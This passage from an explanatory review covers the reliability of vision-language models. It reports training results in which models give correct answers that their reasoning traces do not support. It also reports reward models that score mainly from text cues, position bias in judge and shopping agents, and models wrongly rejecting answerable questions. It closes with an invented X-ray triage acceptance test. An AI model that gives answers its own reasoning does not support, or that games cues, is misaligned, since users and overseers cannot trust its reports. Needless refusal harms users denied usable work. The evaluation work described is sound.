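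Jia and colleagues measure success by reliability-conditioned accuracy, which is ordinary accuracy minus the share of all answers that are correct but judged unsupported by their traces. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several rewards and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the averages, in per cent.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Correct but unsupported | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
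|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Correct answer only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| Plus a score for each step | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Plus a separate score for each reply | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Plus the ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 4.6 points but left reliability-conditioned accuracy almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues had also found that traces and answers generally agreed less as this kind of training continued. On multiple-choice questions, the model often reached one answer in its trace, then chose a different letter or the option nearest to its result.

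Ranking raised reliability-conditioned accuracy from 47.4% to 54.7%. Fewer unsupported answers accounted for 5.0 points of that gain, and higher accuracy accounted for 2.3. Stopping training early might give part of the same gain without extra computation, because with the correct-answer reward the measure peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30 before falling.

The measure is also imperfect. When the content of the options appears only in the image, a judge that is given only the text can't match a letter to the answer in the trace, and may wrongly call the two inconsistent. The judge could make the same mistake when a model switches answers near the end of the trace with little explanation.

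Jia and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems. The model's average accuracy on the five image benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and fewer of its answers conflicted with their traces. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that a model can improve on image questions without learning from images.

### Reward models that hardly use the image

An answer key can't score an open-ended description of an image, so developers often use a reward model instead. The reward model learns from pairs of replies labelled better and worse, then scores new replies. If it can tell good replies from bad ones by their wording, it may never learn to compare them with the image.

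In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three datasets of such pairs. The models picked the better reply in 91.4% of new pairs from their own training dataset, but in only 68.1% of pairs from the other two. Removing the images from the test lowered the first figure by just 2.8 points, so the models had relied mostly on text that happened to predict the label.

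In the POVID dataset, for example, the worse replies were good ones with errors inserted, which often added details that the question had not asked for. A reward model could learn to reject irrelevant detail without checking whether it was true. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on new pairs from that dataset but 47.8% on one of the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Reward models trained without images remained accurate when the better and worse replies were equally long, so differences in length weren't the main cue.

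To measure reliance on text, Li and colleagues used a reward model trained without images to divide each unfamiliar dataset into pairs it judged correctly and pairs it misjudged. The ordinary reward model was, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the misjudged pairs. Some of this gap may exist because those pairs are harder for any model.

Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one. Each training pair receives a weight that depends on the two models' losses, which measure how badly each has judged it:

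weight = text-only loss ÷ (main loss + text-only loss)

The weight is 0.8 when the text-only loss is 2.0 and the main loss is 0.5, but only 0.25 when those losses are 0.1 and 0.3. So training concentrates on pairs where the text misleads and the image helps. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar ones.

The better reward models also chose better replies. On MM-Vet, a test with free-form answers, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. When a standard reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset chose the reply it rated highest out of 64, the score fell to 39.9. With the reweighted version, the score was 44.5. These tests used reward models only to choose among finished replies, so they don't show how a model would change if it were trained on the reward models' scores.

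### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in which part of training they change and in how much extra work they require.

| Remedy | What changes | Main extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed plots | Data | Generating questions with known answers | Coordinate plots, two model sizes |
| Filtered questions | Data | One text-only run over the training set | Three video benchmarks, one model size |
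| Keyword evidence | Reward | Listing what each image contains | Safety requests, four model sizes |
| Ranked answers | Reward | One judge call per question with several correct replies | Five image benchmarks, one model size |
| Reweighted pairs | Reward model | A second reward model during training | Three preference datasets, three model sizes |

The evidence that the model learned from the images is strongest for constructed plots, because Ye and colleagues varied the images and captions in training while keeping the reward the same. But constructed plots also cover the narrowest range of tasks. Ranking has the largest measured gain on ordinary image benchmarks, but most of that gain is in agreement between the trace and the answer, which a model can achieve without examining the image more closely. A judge that could see the image might do better but would cost more to run. All five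 remedies were tested on open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their effect on the strongest current models is uncertain.

Filtering would be the easiest remedy to try for medical images. It needs only the existing questions and a model to attempt them without the X-rays. Constructing questions like those for the plots would require pairs of X-rays that differ only in whether the patient has a pneumothorax, and such pairs are hard to obtain. However, filtering can leave flawed questions in place. Ovcharov found that a stronger model could still answer many of the questions that remained in the Ukrainian exam.

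## Consequences for relying on these systems

A doctor who asks a model what an X-ray shows usually doesn't supply lettered options, so a preference for the letter B can't affect the answer. The wording of the request is more likely to affect it, because the request may suggest a diagnosis. Position preferences matter wherever software gives a model a list to choose from, such as when a judge model picks the better of two replies, a shopping agent picks a product, or a triage tool picks a queue for each X-ray.

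### Judges that compare two answers

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judge models by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. On average, they gave the same verdict both times in only 64.8% of comparisons. They picked the first answer shown both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second both times in 4.2%. Some of the judges accept only text, so these figures don't cover judging images. The reasoning models in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* favoured the last answer instead, so the direction of the preference has to be measured for each judge.

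The effect was larger in *MEDit-Bench* (2026), where models compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. It averaged 37.9% over both orders, so the models chose the AI edits more often overall. Someone who tested only with the human edit first would have concluded the opposite.

Repeating a comparison does not reveal the judges' position preference, because their verdicts were highly consistent when the order stayed the same. *MEDit-Bench* compared a judge's preferences with those of human viewers, always putting the human edit first and taking the majority of three runs. A majority vote reduces random variation but does not remove the position preference. The judge agreed only weakly with the viewers, perhaps partly because the order was fixed.

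Some measures can also miss a position preference. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tests vision-language judges with the answers in both orders and reports the difference in accuracy. If the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% in both orders, so the difference is zero. Counting how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped detects this preference.

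Developers do not always test their systems for spurious cues. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system in which a judge model assesses candidate solutions to visual puzzles. The judge runs three times and receives the candidates in the same order each time. The paper acknowledges that this could favour some candidates but does not measure the effect.

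### Agents that choose from a list

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products and asked which one a customer should buy. GPT-4o picked the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the sellers' claims gave it little reason to prefer either.

The researchers also measured how large a price increase would offset the preference. When the two products were identical, every model tested almost always picked the first. The researchers then raised that product's price until a model picked it only half the time. This took an increase of at most 3.2% for the models that responded most to price, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two small models, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. A preference that decides nearly every tie can therefore have little effect once the options differ, provided the model responds to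 the difference.

Buecheler and colleagues describe the preference for the first option as nearly deterministic in tests with product images. They caution that these controlled tests do not predict behaviour in a live shop, where reviews, searches and several steps of browsing also influence the choice.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Most models showed only modest position preferences when they chose from search results. Qwen3-4B was the exception, picking the third of three identical businesses in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches, compared with 33.3% by chance.

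The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Agents usually accepted the first offer they received, and the second and third were often chosen only 0% to 7% of the time. Shuffling a list would not help if an agent accepts an offer before the others arrive, so the surrounding software would have to hold the offers until it could present them together.

A position preference can also change when a provider updates a model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, but the official release favoured those in the top row. A company that had corrected for the preview's preference would have made the release version's bias worse.

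### Option order compared with damaged inputs

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 273 multiple-choice questions that combine text, sound and either a picture or a video. The study then reordered the options, removed parts of the input or damaged it, so the effect of option order can be compared with other threats to accuracy. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

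| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Options in the worst of four orders | 2.3 |
| 70% of the sound muted | 7.5 |
| 70% of the words deleted | 11.3 |
| Heavy noise on the picture or video | 11.4 |
| Picture or video removed | 12.6 |
| Picture or video and sound both removed | 32.9 |

Accuracy averaged 73.16% over the four option orders and 70.86% in the worst order, and 94.1% of answers stayed the same in every order. With only the text, the models scored 15.96 points above chance, about a third of their above-chance score with the full input. Most of their above-chance accuracy therefore depended on the pictures and sound.

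The image damage in the table is severe, however. With light noise, Gemini 3 Flash lost 2.2 points and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost almost nothing, so option order can matter as much as a slightly noisy image. Under heavy noise, the gap between the average and worst option orders also grew, from 2.3 to 3.2 points, as one would expect if a preference for certain options has more influence when the evidence is weak.

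Kang and colleagues also gave damaged questions to people and compared results on those where the original answer was still defensible. With the most harmful visual damage, the models lost 10.97 points and the people lost 2.20, so the damage did not simply make the questions impossible.

They also claim that a damaged picture does more harm than a missing one, by an average of 1.93 points. Their accuracy tables do not clearly support this, since the models averaged 62.4% with heavy visual noise and 61.2% with no picture or video. It is unclear whether software should withhold a poor picture from a model.

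Damaged inputs also made the models' confidence ratings less useful. Four models rated their confidence as low, medium or high. With intact inputs, 17.1% of their wrong answers came with high confidence. When the text, picture and sound were all damaged, 31.5% did, even though the standard prompt warned that the inputs might be degraded. A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a person would therefore miss a larger share of the errors when the inputs are poor.

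### Declining to answer

A dependable tool should decline to answer when an image does not contain the needed information. Tests of this ability mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and the wording can reveal which are unanswerable.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, looked for such cues in several tests. They gave a model only the question and any answer options, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity. On the MM-UPD test, the classifier was 90.17% accurate at identifying which questions were answerable. Images can also contain cues. Another test, TUBench, creates unanswerable questions about tables by blanking out cells. A classifier that received only the image identified these questions with more than 99% accuracy.

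A model could therefore do well on these tests by recognising the unanswerable items by their appearance or wording, though a trained classifier's success does not show that ordinary models do this.

To build the VAD-R test, He and Chen used unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording predicted the label. A text-only classifier then scored 48.22%, no better than guessing. But they used the same model's internal activity for both the filtering and the check, so the wording might still contain cues that another model could use.

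They then tested eleven models with two kinds of prompt. One contained only the image and the question, and the other asked whether the question was answerable. The table shows the average results in per cent.

| Models | Prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | Question only | 11.4 | 100.0 |
| Eight open models | Asked if answerable | 78.0 | 77.2 |
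| Three closed models | Question only | 16.3 | 98.0 |
| Three closed models | Asked if answerable | 94.9 | 68.4 |

Asking the models to check made them decline far more of the unanswerable questions, but the closed models also rejected 31.6% of the answerable ones. In a hospital, that would mean sending back almost a third of the usable films. A test that measures only how often a model correctly declines would miss these wrong rejections.

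He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to decide explicitly whether to answer or decline before replying, which raised the share of correct choices on VAD-R from 56.67% to 86.33%. The training questions came from the same source as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on questions from other sources.

### Noticing a faulty question

A request can also contain an error. In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in mathematical questions about images. One question states that there are only four rings when the picture shows eight. Others contain contradictory conditions, misused terms or faulty reasoning.

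The ten models pointed out between 3.67% and 21.95% of the errors when the prompt didn't tell them to check for errors, and between 19.33% and 58.14% when it did. GPT-4o went from 4.71% to 55.14%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best without the instruction, went from 21.95% to 57.72%. Stronger models have since replaced most of these.

All 4,200 test prompts contain an error, so the results do not show how often a reminder makes a model object to a sound question. A model that always claimed to have found an error might score well. He and Chen's results suggest that false alarms could be common.

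The test may also underrate some models. One of its seven error types is irrelevant information that doesn't affect the answer. A model that ignores such information without mentioning it has handled it sensibly, but Yang and colleagues count this as a failure to detect an error.

### From laboratory tests to live use

All of these studies are laboratory tests. The shopping agents did not spend customers' money, the judges compared benchmark material, and the questions about unanswerable or faulty inputs used photographs and mathematics problems instead of patients' medical images. The results show that these failures occur, but they don't measure how often a patient waits longer or a buyer pays more because of them.

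Rates could be lower in live use, because a hospital's software may catch a failed upload before the model runs and a radiologist may notice a wrong answer. They could also be higher, because doctors write hurried requests and films taken in an emergency may be poor. A hospital therefore needs to test the complete tool on its own cases.

### An acceptance test for a triage tool

In the following example, the hospital, the tool and all the counts are invented. The tool reads a chest X-ray and the doctor's written request, then picks "urgent", "routine" or "cannot assess" from a list. It also rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The hospital is considering three uses:

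- moving urgent films to the front of the queue, while a radiologist still reads every film;
- clearing all routine films without a radiologist;
- clearing routine films without a radiologist only when the tool reports high confidence.

Staff collect 100 pairs of recent patients, matched for age, sex and type of film. One patient in each pair has a pneumothorax and no chest drain, since a drain would give the diagnosis away. The other patient has no finding that needs urgent attention. Staff run every case twice without changes to see how much the answers vary by themselves. They then make four changes, one at a time:

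1. They shuffle the list, which normally begins with "urgent".
2. They reword the request, and a doctor confirms that its medical meaning is the same.
3. They exchange the two films in each pair but leave the requests where they are.
4. They remove the film.

The table shows how many films the tool marks urgent in the runs that include a film.

| What the tool receives | Pneumothorax films marked urgent (of 100) | Other films marked urgent (of 100) |
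|---|---|---|
| Original case | 90 | 6 |
| Original case, second run | 89 | 7 |
| Shuffled list with "urgent" last | 84 | 3 |
| Reworded request | 90 | 7 |
| Request from the other patient in the pair | 62 | 31 |

The totals barely change when staff reword the requests. Opposite changes could cancel out in the totals, so staff also count the films whose answers change. Answers change for 3 films after rewording and for 4 between the two identical runs, so this check gives no reason to block any of the uses.

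When "urgent" is moved to the end of the list, the tool marks nine fewer films as urgent. It seems to favour options near the top, although staff would need more cases to measure the effect well. This need not stop staff from reordering the queue if "urgent" stays at the top of the list, where the bias causes extra alarms rather than extra misses. But staff should repeat the test before making any change to the list.

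Exchanging the films gives the most serious result. If the tool ignored the requests, it would still mark about 90 pneumothorax films and 6 other films as urgent. If it ignored the films, those numbers would be reversed. The actual counts, 62 and 31, show that it uses both. This is not a fault in itself, since a radiologist also considers the request. However, the tool misses 38 of the 100 pneumothoraces when the film is paired with a request for a patient who did not have one, compared with 10 when it is paired with the patient's own request. Patients whose pneumothorax nobody suspects most need the film to be read correctly. Given this result, the tool should not be used to clear routine films without a radiologist.

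Relying on the tool's confidence does not solve the problem. The tool marks all 38 missed films routine, 27 of them with high confidence, compared with 3 of the 10 misses in the original cases. If a radiologist read only the films that the tool had not marked routine with high confidence, nobody would see those 27, so the result should rule out the third use as well.

Without a film, the only correct answer is "cannot assess". The tool gives that answer for 150 of the 200 requests, but marks 38 routine and 12 urgent. These 50 errors should rule out all three uses for now, because even a tool that only reorders the queue could send a patient to the back after a failed upload. Models often describe images they never received, so the hospital should not rely on a better prompt to fix this. A simple program can check that a readable film has arrived before the model runs. Staff would then repeat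 this part of the test on the complete system and count how many readable films it rejects.

If that check succeeds, the hospital could try using the tool to reorder the queue. It would still have to monitor waiting times, because every film the tool wrongly moves forward delays others.

### What passing would not prove

Suppose a later version marks all 100 pneumothorax films urgent, whichever request comes with them. Its true miss rate could still be 3%, since a tool with that rate has about a 5% chance of catching all of 100 independent cases (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With no misses in 300 films, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate.

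The test could also miss a cue on the film itself. If staff usually X-ray very ill patients in bed, a marker that says "portable" may help predict which films are urgent. When staff swap two films, the marker moves with the image, so a tool that relies on it appears to follow the film correctly. Matching the pairs by type of film reduces this problem, but only for the differences that staff think to match. Staff would need to cover the marker and run the same films again to test for it directly.

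Passing the test would also not show that the tool's explanations are reliable, because the test compares only answers and confidence. The result applies only to the version and settings that staff tested. A new release can reverse a preference, as happened with the Gemini update, so the hospital should keep its test cases private and rerun them after each change.

Finally, the test doesn't measure how the tool affects the radiologists who will use it. They might read a film less carefully after the tool has marked it routine, even if the hospital requires them to read every film. To find out, the hospital would have to compare their readings with and without the tool's label.
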